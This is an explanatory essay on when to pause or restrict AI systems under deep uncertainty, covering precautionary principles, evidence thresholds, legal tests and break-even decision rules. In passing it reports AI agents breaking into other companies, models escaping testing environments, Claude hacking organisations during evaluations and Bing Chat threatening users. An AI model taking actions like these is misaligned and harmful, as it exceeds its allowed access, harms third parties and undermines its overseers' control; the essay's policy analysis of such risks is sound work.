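# When to pause or restrict AI systems on speculative rather than observed hazard: threshold rules under deep uncertainty

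## What a precautionary threshold is

A precautionary threshold is a rule, set in advance, for what finding is enough to pause, restrict or withdraw a technology before it causes the feared harm. AI companies now slow their own work on such grounds, and two restrictions from 2026 show how much the grounds can differ.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The month before, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

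Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 November that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

### Observed and speculative hazards

An observed hazard is a source of harm that has caused at least one real incident or measured injury. AI agents breaking into other companies' computers became an observed hazard in July 2026. A speculative hazard is a possible source of harm that people infer from a mechanism, a trend or an argument, with no recorded case of the harm. Calling a hazard speculative does not imply that the evidence for it is weak. If engineers calculate that a new type of bridge will fail in a high wind, the hazard is speculative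 until one does, but the engineers may well be right.

Most cases, including these two, fall somewhere between observed and speculative hazard. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the break-in, and the other was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The second reason was an inference about what Astra could do.

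Anthropic's delay is mixed in the opposite way, as a precaution that observed incidents may have influenced. In the statement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the decision was not caused by an incident or by a credible concern that one "had occurred". That wording leaves open how far earlier incidents had shaped the company's worries. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) places the announcement after a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others were found to have escaped their testing environments. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations.

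Whether a hazard counts as observed or speculative depends on how one describes the harm. AI agents have broken into companies during tests several times, but there is no recorded case of an AI system escaping its developer's control for good and doing damage on a national scale. A break-in during a test is a direct instance of the smaller harm but only evidence about the larger one. People who disagree over whether a hazard is "real yet" are often talking about different harms.

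### Hazard, exposure and risk

The hazard of drain cleaner is its capacity to burn skin, which is the same on a shop shelf, in a locked shed and on a kitchen floor. Exposure is people's contact with it, including who can reach the bottle, how many of them, how often and for how long. Risk combines the two into the chance that somebody gets burnt, weighted by how bad the burn would be.

In the simplest case this is a multiplication:

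expected harm = number of people exposed × chance of injury for each × severity of an injury

Suppose ten toddlers at a nursery can reach a bottle of caustic cleaner, and each has a 1% chance a year of a burn. The nursery should expect one burn every ten years. Locking the cupboard reduces the number of toddlers exposed, and therefore the expected harm, to zero, though the cleaner is as caustic as before. Switching to a weaker cleaner leaves all ten exposed but makes a burn less likely and less severe.

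AI companies try to reduce both factors in that multiplication. OpenAI lists among its safeguards alignment, which reduces the hazard by making a model less likely to take harmful actions, and security measures, which reduce exposure by limiting what the model can reach. Johnson also reports that Anthropic restricted its own employees' use of a new model while it continued testing, which limited exposure.

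The comparison with a bottle of lye is imperfect, because lye is equally caustic whoever bottles it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the hazard from AI depends on the developer. Whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trained it. He therefore rejects the view that AI carries a set probability of disaster. Amodei heads a company that builds these systems and has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument doesn't rely on his authority. Two models with equal skill at breaking into networks may differ a great deal in how readily they do it, so a test of what a model *can* do catches only part of the hazard.

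### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

In decision theory, "risk" also refers to a state of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three such states. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, as a casino can with a roulette wheel. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but have only partial and imprecise probabilities, or none. Under *ignorance*, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

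Deep uncertainty covers the second and third states and adds disagreement: the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model or the full list of outcomes. A case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (1997), which the encyclopedia works through, shows what this does to a decision. A lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing. One group of scientists thinks the iron will save the lake and that the lake will die without it. A second group thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third that it will die whatever anyone does. All agree that the iron will do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Set the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5:

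| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

(The encyclopedia prints the first figure as 5, but its own regret figures require −5.)

If there were agreed probabilities, the authorities could compare expected values, and adding the iron would be better whenever the first group's theory had a probability above 5/12, or about 42%. Without agreed probabilities, they need another rule. Under *maximin*, they would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is doing nothing (−12 against −17). Under *minimax regret*, they would choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is adding the iron (5 against 7). Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded had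 one known the truth. Hansson defends maximin as the properly precautionary rule, on the grounds that precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits forgone. So people who accept every number in the table and agree to be cautious can still disagree about whether to add the iron.

Deep uncertainty and speculative hazard often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The collapse of a bridge that has never fallen is a speculative hazard, yet engineers may all agree on its probability. AI agents breaking into real companies is an observed hazard, but there is no agreed probability that next year's models will do it on a larger scale.

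### The precautionary principle and its three parts

The precautionary principle behind threshold rules predates concern about AI, and its best-known statements come from environmental policy. Its appeal comes partly from past failures, such as the handling of asbestos. Regulators often disregarded possible harms because a causal link had not been scientifically proven, and by the time proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

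Most versions of the precautionary principle share three elements, which the encyclopedia, following Sandin (1999) and Manson (2002), gives as harm, uncertainty and action. Together they form a conditional rule. If an activity threatens a certain kind of harm (the harm condition), and the support for that threat is good enough (the evidence condition), then somebody should take a certain measure (the remedy). Versions differ in which harms they cover, how much support they require and which measure they prescribe.

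| | Harm condition | Evidence condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | No stated minimum; a lack of full certainty is no excuse for delay | Cost-effective measures, within each state's capabilities |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment | Some causal links may still lack full proof | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
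| "Prove it harmless" | Any harm at all | Nobody has ruled the harm out | A ban until the proponent proves safety |

The Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference on environment and development, has a weaker text than its reputation suggests. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, states may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can still decline to act for other reasons, such as a measure costing too much, without violating the declaration.

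The Wingspread Statement, written by around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, drops Rio's requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible. It says that measures *should* be taken, whereas Rio only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing them. It also requires the decision process to be open and democratic, to include the people whom the activity may affect, and to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action.

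The strongest version of the precautionary principle nearly abolishes the evidence condition. A critic only has to raise a possible harm, and the proponent must then prove that it won't happen. In Hansson's lake example, nobody can prove that either adding the iron or leaving the lake alone is harmless, so the authorities may do neither. Cases like this are the basis for the objection that the principle paralyses those who follow it, and the objection also applies to AI. Amodei opposes a general halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. If every unrefuted fear counts as a reason for a ban, this one must count as a reason against it, since no one can prove it groundless.

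The objection is much weaker against versions with a real evidence condition. Resnik (2003, 2004), whom the encyclopedia also discusses, asks for "reasonable measures" against threats that are "plausible and serious". A plausible threat needs scientific arguments behind it, such as analogy, precedent or explanatory power, though it need not be probable. A reasonable measure should, among other things, be effective, cost-effective and in proportion to the threat. These conditions are sensible, but they all rely on adjectives that people can interpret differently. Two people who accept Resnik's principle can disagree about whether the same AI model poses a plausible threat, and they may have to settle the question when the model is ready for release and a lot of money depends on the answer.

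### The working parts of a threshold rule

A threshold rule tries to have that argument early. It replaces the adjectives with something that people can check, and it settles the consequence before anyone knows which model will be the first to meet it. Take a riverside road that floods when the water reaches 5 metres. A rule for closing it has five working parts:

1. What the rule measures: the height of the water at a gauge.
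2. The level at which the rule fires: 4 metres, say.
3. The safety margin, which is the gap between that level and the level thought dangerous. Here it is 1 metre, which buys time to clear the cars and allows for a faulty gauge.
4. The restriction: the council closes the road.
5. The release condition, meaning the finding or date that lifts the restriction. The road might reopen once the water has stayed below 3.5 metres for a day.

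The trigger is the finding that sets off the restriction, such as a water-level reading of 4 metres that closes a road expected to flood at 5 metres. When the hazard is speculative, the 5 metres is itself a guess, because nobody has yet seen the road flood. The 1-metre margin then has to cover doubt about where the danger begins as well as error in the gauge.

Some rules now in use at AI companies have most of these parts. OpenAI's August post describes automated monitors that watch its models during training and page the safety, security and research teams when they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule applies "prove it harmless" on a very small scale, where it is workable because an unnecessary pause does little harm and half an hour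 is often enough to check. The post gives no condition for restarting after such a pause.

Legislative proposals tend to specify less. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, quotes Amodei's suggestion of blocking models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This includes a quantity (capability), a restriction (no training or no deployment) and a rough release condition (better safeguards), but it leaves the level unspecified and has no margin.

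Threshold rules for AI fall into two broad families according to what they measure, the first item on the list. A proximity-based threshold depends on how near a system is to a capability that people judge dangerous; OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattack is one example. An exposure-based threshold depends on how many people or systems a technology can affect, for how long and with what access. These names are descriptive labels, not standard terms in AI policy or risk regulation. In the drain-cleaner example, proximity corresponds to how caustic the liquid is, and exposure to how many people can reach the bottle. A highly capable model that six researchers use on an isolated computer could trigger a proximity-based threshold but not an exposure-based one, while a mediocre chatbot with a hundred million users could do the reverse.

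## How much evidence a speculative hazard needs

Before applying a rule to a speculative hazard, people have to agree on how much evidence to require. If almost any reason for concern is enough, the rule restricts everything, including the precautions it calls for. Requiring proof of harm delays action until after the damage the rule was meant to prevent.

### Why a bare possibility is too little

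The "prove it harmless" rule has almost no evidence condition, and it ends in paralysis. The philosopher Neil Manson finds the same flaw in a version limited to catastrophes, the "catastrophe principle". His objection, which Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, set out, comes to this:

1. If an activity might, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe, people must take a precaution against it.
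2. Any precaution might also, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe in the long run.
3. So people must take the precaution, and they must also avoid it.

Pascal's wager has the same flaw. Pascal recommended Christian belief because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. His critics answer that God might instead punish people who believe just to be safe and reward those who follow the evidence. Anyone can propose a bare possibility without evidence, so there is always an opposing one. A new AI model might help someone start a pandemic, but it might also help stop one, so not training it could also lead to deaths.

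The second premise is hard to deny. Rejecting the first by requiring some evidence doesn't fully answer the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, because his version of the argument relies on real risks. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) points out that every option open to a regulator, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so the strong form of the principle forbids all of them. Strict testing of medicines, for example, keeps harmful drugs from patients but also delays useful ones. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they feel losses more than forgone gains, notice the dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook a regulation's effects elsewhere.

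According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that Sunstein is attacking a position few people hold. Randall argues that most versions of the precautionary principle cover only severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. His reply works well where a precaution costs money and the hazard could kill people. It works less well for AI, because some opponents of a halt predict that halting would also be catastrophic.

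The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) has a formal objection, and it applies even to a principle that ignores negligible risks. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, takes Peterson's four premises apart. In plain words they are:

- **Precaution:** if two acts could lead to equally bad disasters, prefer the act that is sufficiently less likely to do so, unless the disasters are negligibly unlikely.
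- **Trade-off:** if an act becomes more likely to bring a small benefit in place of a large one, some reduction in its chance of disaster would make up for that exactly.
- **Dominance:** do not prefer one act to another that does at least as well however the world turns out.
- **Ordering:** preferences rank all the acts, without contradictions or circles.

Peterson proved that these cannot all hold. The clash is easiest to see with made-up probabilities, although he uses only rough likelihoods:

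| | Disaster | Large benefit | Small benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model now | 2% | 60% | 38% |
| Delay it | 1% | 40% | 59% |

The trade-off premise implies that some exchange of this kind makes the two options exactly equal. Suppose this is the one. The precaution premise implies that delay is better, since it halves the chance of disaster. The options can't be equal if one is better, so we must reject a premise, and Peterson rejects the precaution premise.

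Boyer-Kassem would drop the trade-off premise. He argues that some outcomes are treated as disasters because no benefit can make up for them, so a defender of precaution has no reason to accept the premise. He adds that Peterson's framework needs a complete list of possible outcomes, which people often lack. The damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, for example, came as a surprise.

His defence rejects every trade-off between ordinary benefits and the chance of disaster. Anyone who adopts it must accept any delay that noticeably lowers that chance, however long the delay lasts and however many ordinary benefits are lost, and few supporters of an AI pause would accept that.

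### Steel's consistency test

A common reply to the charge of paralysis is to require a minimum level of evidence that a hazard is real. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that this is inadequate on its own, because the rule still contradicts itself whenever the evidence that the precaution is harmful also meets the minimum. If there is decent evidence that an AI model is dangerous and equally decent evidence that withholding it is dangerous, the rule recommends both withholding the model and releasing it.

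Steel therefore adds a requirement he calls *consistency*. The version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. The harms of pausing must meet the same standards of evidence and severity as the harms of proceeding. A further requirement, *efficiency*, is to prefer the least burdensome of the precautions that pass. To build a rule, one first decides which harm it should prevent, then chooses the lowest evidence bar at which the rule does not forbid the precaution it requires.

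Steel applies the test to climate policy. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, which he counts as a catastrophe. A carbon tax high enough to matter would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, which he does not count as one. A rule against catastrophes can therefore recommend the tax without also forbidding it. Preventive war is a harder case because an invasion could itself cause catastrophes, so a rule that justified it by pointing to a possible catastrophe would also forbid it.

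A rule might call for a worldwide halt to AI development whenever someone can describe how AI might cause a catastrophe. But the same rule also counts against the halt, because Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would then build the technology first meets the same standard. The rule's supporters could require stronger evidence, so that only one of the two fears qualifies, or they could choose a smaller restriction. Much weaker evidence can justify a two-week pause in one company's training, such as OpenAI's in August 2026, because it is hard to describe how such a pause would cause a catastrophe.

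The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on the restriction. Randall's general formula also links the two. If there is evidence stronger than *E* of a threat more serious than *T*, we should apply a remedy more potent than *R*. He would also accept weaker evidence when the remedy is likely to produce more. A short pause has this advantage only if someone tests the model during it.

Applying Steel's test requires deciding what counts as a catastrophe. The reviewer of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one, and complains that Steel relies on examples where the answer seems obvious. The answer is often not obvious with AI. If a five-year halt delayed medicines that would have saved a million people, some would call that a catastrophe and others would call it an ordinary consequence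 of being careful. Both groups could apply the test correctly and reach opposite conclusions, though they would know what they disagreed about.

### Five levels of evidence

The possible evidence thresholds for a speculative hazard can be roughly ordered from lax to strict, though there is no standard scale.

| Level of evidence | What people can point to | An AI hazard at this level |
|---|---|---|
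| Logical possibility | Nothing rules the harm out | A chatbot now in use is plotting against humanity and hiding every sign of it |
| Described mechanism | A chain of steps, each of which someone could check | A model helps a small group make a biological weapon |
| Model or laboratory demonstration | A controlled test in which an important step happens | A model that screens job applicants discriminates in ways its developer has not noticed |
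| Near miss | A real event that could have led to the harm but stopped short | An AI system escapes its developer's control for good |
| Recorded harm | At least one real case | AI agents break into other companies' computers |

The claim that a chatbot is plotting stays on the lowest level because its supporters have explained away all the evidence against it in advance. They say a plotting chatbot would behave well too, so good behavior can't count against the claim.

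The biological weapon is at least one level higher because its steps can be tested. In a RAND exercise, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of researchers play hostile groups planning a biological attack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that access to a language model made little appreciable difference to the plans. This is evidence about the models of the time, but it can't show that later models are harmless. If a similar exercise found that access made the plans appreciably better, the hazard would move up a level.

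Test results support the concern about hidden discrimination in AI models. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites several studies in which such models still showed subtler biases in the words and concepts they linked with different groups. These tests establish bias in the model, but it takes a further step to connect that bias to someone losing a job.

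The top two levels share some evidence because the 2026 break-ins are both recorded cases of the smaller harm and near misses for a lasting loss of control.

A higher level means better evidence that the hazard is real, not that the harm is worse or more likely. A string of safe outcomes can also mislead people about a hazard. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings before the tenth launch.

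Requiring a recorded harm before acting is the strictest bar, and it makes sense for hazards that people can survive and learn from. A city can put up a traffic light after the first accident at a junction. For a harm that can happen only once, such as human extinction, this bar means never acting to prevent it. Turner and Hartzell describe a milder version of this problem, which they call the *threshold problem*. The stricter the evidence condition, the more science people need before they can apply the precautionary principle, until a rule meant for scientific uncertainty can no longer be used when the science is uncertain. For the worst harms, a workable bar lies somewhere between a described mechanism and a near miss.

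### Two legal tests

Courts have had to decide how much evidence a speculative hazard needs. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (case T-13/99), Pfizer challenged a European ban on using the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. The ban addressed a concern that bacteria would become resistant in animals and that the resistance would spread to people. The EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims on 11 September 2002, according to a case summary from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

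*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, reports that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious its effects would be. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that nobody had scientifically verified. They first had to assess how probable and how serious the harm would be. The court therefore ruled out the lowest of the five levels and did not require the highest. A described mechanism would probably need some scientific support to pass.

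Under the SPS Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country must normally base measures that protect food safety and animal and plant health on a risk assessment. When the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a country to adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, as long as it seeks more information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

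Japan invoked this exception to defend its restrictions on American apples, which it feared would bring in fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. In 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Japan. It held that evidence is "insufficient" when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, and that scientific uncertainty alone does not make it so. Scientists had studied fire blight for about two centuries, so there was plenty of evidence for an assessment even if some doubt remained.

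Evidence about an AI model is insufficient if the model shows a new ability that nobody yet knows how to test, but merely uncertain if researchers have run 20 good tests and the results leave some doubt. By the reasoning in the apples case, only the untested ability would justify a stopgap restriction. For the well-tested one, the regulator would have to carry out the assessment and use its results to defend any restriction.

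Neither test governs a company that pauses its own training, but both show that a legal system can require more than conjecture without requiring proof, which critics of strong precaution often doubt.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The argument over evidence in AI policy became heated in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models. He wrote that the approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had complained in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

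*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, makes a more careful case. Bommasani and a larger group followed it with an article in *Science* in 2025. The 2024 paper asks that risks "meet a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers want to pursue "highly committal" policy, so it too ties the evidence to the restriction. The paper also calls for research on the *marginal* risk of AI, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do without it. If a would-be poisoner can find a recipe in a library, a chatbot that provides the same recipe adds little danger.

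In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained on days with a 30% forecast, but there is no such record for someone who gives a 30% chance of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should stay noncommittal and not act on speculative estimates.

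The objection that estimates of extinction risk from AI lack a track record is correct, but it applies to low estimates as well as high ones. The record of past extinctions supports an estimate of 0.1% no more than one of 30%. The objection therefore counts against using either figure, and it leaves open how to decide without one. Some decision rules need no probabilities, so distrust of the estimates is not by itself a reason to carry on.

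Casper and colleagues think that a high bar for evidence delays action and also keeps evidence from appearing. Companies control much of what outsiders can learn. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. A policy that waits for measurements will also neglect harms that are hard to measure.

They also draw on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where industries asked for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco told the US Congress, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." They compare such statements with recent ones about AI, and point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

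The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence of a hazard, but a poor reason to stop asking for it. Tobacco companies abused the argument that more evidence was needed, but it can still be correct when someone else makes it. The hazards of tobacco and fossil fuels also turned out to be real, and a fair test would include alarms that turned out to be false.

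Their proposal is more persuasive. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that knowing little about the risks is a reason to adopt process regulation, which would require companies to register their models, assess them and report incidents. A registration rule that covers the wrong company results in unnecessary paperwork.

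The two camps largely agree on rules that gather evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also call for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal gives regulators no particular role in them. The camps disagree mainly over measures that require more of developers than paperwork. A pause is one such measure, because it stops a developer from doing something. The case for evidence-gathering rules therefore does not justify a pause, except perhaps a short one to run tests.

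In December 2024 the investor Martin Casado wrote that talk of AI's marginal risks was mostly about "research questions and hypotheticals". Since the break-ins of 2026, one hazard is no longer hypothetical, but mass casualties remain speculative.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected against a harm that arrives first. Better research eases the dilemma only if it advances faster than the technology.

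### Building hazard scenarios on purpose

All of this assumes that somebody has thought of the hazard. Carpenter and colleagues argue that for advanced AI, often nobody has. When a new drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so they only need to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, nobody has a full list of what could go wrong. People also tend to infer future dangers only from past ones, which the paper calls the *Lucretius problem*.

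It sorts possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. The aim is to move as many as possible out of the unimagined group before they occur, in three steps:

1. One team writes detailed scenarios, including what causes the disaster and what might limit it.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do.
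3. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the process starts again with new scenarios.

American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. For 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta. It specified the street corner, 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but an insurer could use these details to look up which buildings it covered downwind and begin adding up its losses.

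The arithmetic behind such estimates is simple in its basic form. If disasters of a certain kind arrive at random at a steady average rate, and the size of each loss does not depend on how many there are, then:

expected loss per year = average number of disasters per year × average loss per disaster

If a disaster happens once every 50 years and causes an average loss of $10 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. Someone who has not imagined the disaster cannot make this calculation, because they have no loss to put into it. Carpenter and colleagues extend the calculation into a more elaborate model and conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, their process gives better estimates than relying on observed disasters alone.

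The method can also reduce alarm, because writing out each step of a catastrophe makes an implausible step easier to spot. But a vivid story often seems more believable as it gains detail, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters should help. The underwriters will still have much less to work with than they had in Atlanta, where the bomb was imaginary but the physics of caesium and the price of the buildings were well known. A good AI scenario can raise a hazard from a bare possibility to a described mechanism, but raising it further takes a test or an incident.

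## Setting the level from the costs of error

A hazard can have good enough evidence behind it and still be too unlikely to justify a pause. How likely it must be depends on how bad each of two possible mistakes would be: restricting a harmless system (a *false alarm*) or failing to restrict a dangerous one (a *miss*). The worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the lower the probability at which pausing makes sense.

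### The break-even probability

Suppose a pause costs *C*, whether or not the hazard is real. The disaster has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and the pause would remove a share *e* of that expected loss. Then:

expected cost of carrying on = *pL*

expected cost of pausing = *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

Pausing is cheaper when *C* is less than *peL*, so the break-even probability, *p\**, is:

*p\** = *C* / (*eL*)

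If a pause costs $10 billion and would halve the expected loss from a $1,000 billion disaster, the break-even probability of disaster is 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%. At a probability of 3%, carrying on costs $30 billion on average and pausing costs $25 billion, including the remaining expected loss. At 1%, carrying on costs $10 billion and pausing costs $15 billion.

The case for a pause depends as much on *e* as on *p*, though people who argue about pauses mostly argue about *p*. If the same pause removed only a tenth of the loss, the break-even probability would be 10%. If it removed none of the loss, it would never be justified, however likely the disaster. So someone can think a catastrophe quite likely and still oppose a pause, because they expect a less careful rival to build the same system a few months later.

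A larger possible disaster, by contrast, lowers the break-even probability. If *L* rises to $100,000 billion, roughly the world's annual output, the break-even probability falls to 0.02%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) bases its case on this relationship, arguing that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be for a warning to deserve attention. NASA failed to apply this principle when it dismissed Roger Boisjoly and the other engineers who warned against launching Challenger.

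A large enough *L* can outweigh any probability, however small, so somebody who wants to stop a project need only describe a sufficiently enormous disaster. Philosophers call this trick "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair defence of applying the rule to AI, but it doesn't protect the rule from the same trick elsewhere. Preventing that requires an evidence condition, which keeps a disaster out of the sum until somebody has described how it would happen.

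The formula also gives the same weight to a dollar lost to a disaster as to a dollar lost to delay, and it leaves out what people learn during the pause. That learning can justify pausing at a lower probability.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

There is no accepted way to estimate *p* for AI catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concluded that the field has few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios. Nuclear engineers estimate how often each part of a reactor breaks and combine the results, but this method requires a full list of possible failures, and no such list exists for AI.

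Regulators can't wait for a better estimate, because doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose the parties agree only that the probability is between 0.1% and 10%. The break-even level of 2% falls inside that range, so the formula can't determine whether to act. Three other rules can, but they give different answers.

*Worst-case reasoning* means judging each option at the probability that makes it look worst, which here is 10% for both. Carrying on then costs $100 billion on average, and pausing costs *C* plus $50 billion, so the rule is to pause whenever *C* is below $50 billion.

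*Minimax regret* means choosing the option with the smaller worst-case regret. If the true probability is 0.1%, a pause costing *C* billion dollars prevents $0.5 billion in expected losses, so the regret from pausing is *C* − 0.5 billion. If the probability is 10%, the pause prevents $50 billion in expected losses, so the regret from carrying on is 50 − *C* billion. The two regrets are equal when the pause costs $25.25 billion, and pausing is the better choice under this rule if it costs less.

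*Best-case reasoning* uses 0.1% throughout. Carrying on costs $1 billion and pausing costs *C* plus $0.5 billion, so the rule favors pausing only if *C* is below $0.5 billion.

| Rule | Acts as if the probability were | Pauses if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 10% | $50 billion |
| Minimax regret | 5.05% | $25.25 billion |
| Best case | 0.1% | $0.5 billion |

The middle column shows that each of these rules still uses a probability from the range and applies the ordinary formula to it. With two options, minimax regret uses the exact midpoint. That choice isn't neutral, because the middle depends on the scale. A person who thinks in orders of magnitude would put the middle of this range at 1%, ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top, and would refuse to pay more than $5 billion. That person would reject the $10 billion pause, while minimax regret would favor it.

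All three rules also depend only on the ends of the range. If one expert persuades the others to raise the top from 10% to 20%, the worst-case limit doubles to $100 billion and the minimax-regret limit nearly doubles, even if nobody thinks 20% is likely. This gives anyone with a stake in the decision a reason to try to move the ends.

The maximin rule from Hansson's lake example is a cruder form of worst-case reasoning that ignores probabilities. Suppose a pause would halve the damage from a $1 trillion disaster. Its worst outcome is a $500 billion loss plus the cost of pausing, so crude maximin would justify spending up to $500 billion on it. If the pause would instead halve the chance of the disaster, its worst outcome is the full $1 trillion loss plus the cost of pausing. That is worse than the disaster alone, so crude maximin would justify spending nothing, even though the break-even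 formula values the two pauses equally. Most pauses reduce the chance of a disaster without ruling it out, so anyone defending them by worst-case reasoning needs the version that uses the range of probabilities.

### When worst-case reasoning is reasonable

Maximin is far too cautious a rule to use for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option that yields either 7 or 6 and one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of eight to avoid a possible loss of one, even if the second option has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

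The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

1. Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

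Buying insurance is his everyday example. A homeowner would hardly notice the saved premium but could not cope with losing the house.

A two-week pause in one company's training can plausibly meet all four conditions. A five-year worldwide halt has difficulty meeting the second, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and income that AI might bring in those years. According to the encyclopedia, the guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, and people who expect authoritarian states to ignore the halt think it would not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

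The economist Jonathan Aldred (2013) reads the second condition more strictly, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This reading gives the rule a firmer basis but, like Boyer-Kassem's defence of precaution, it implies that no delay is too long.

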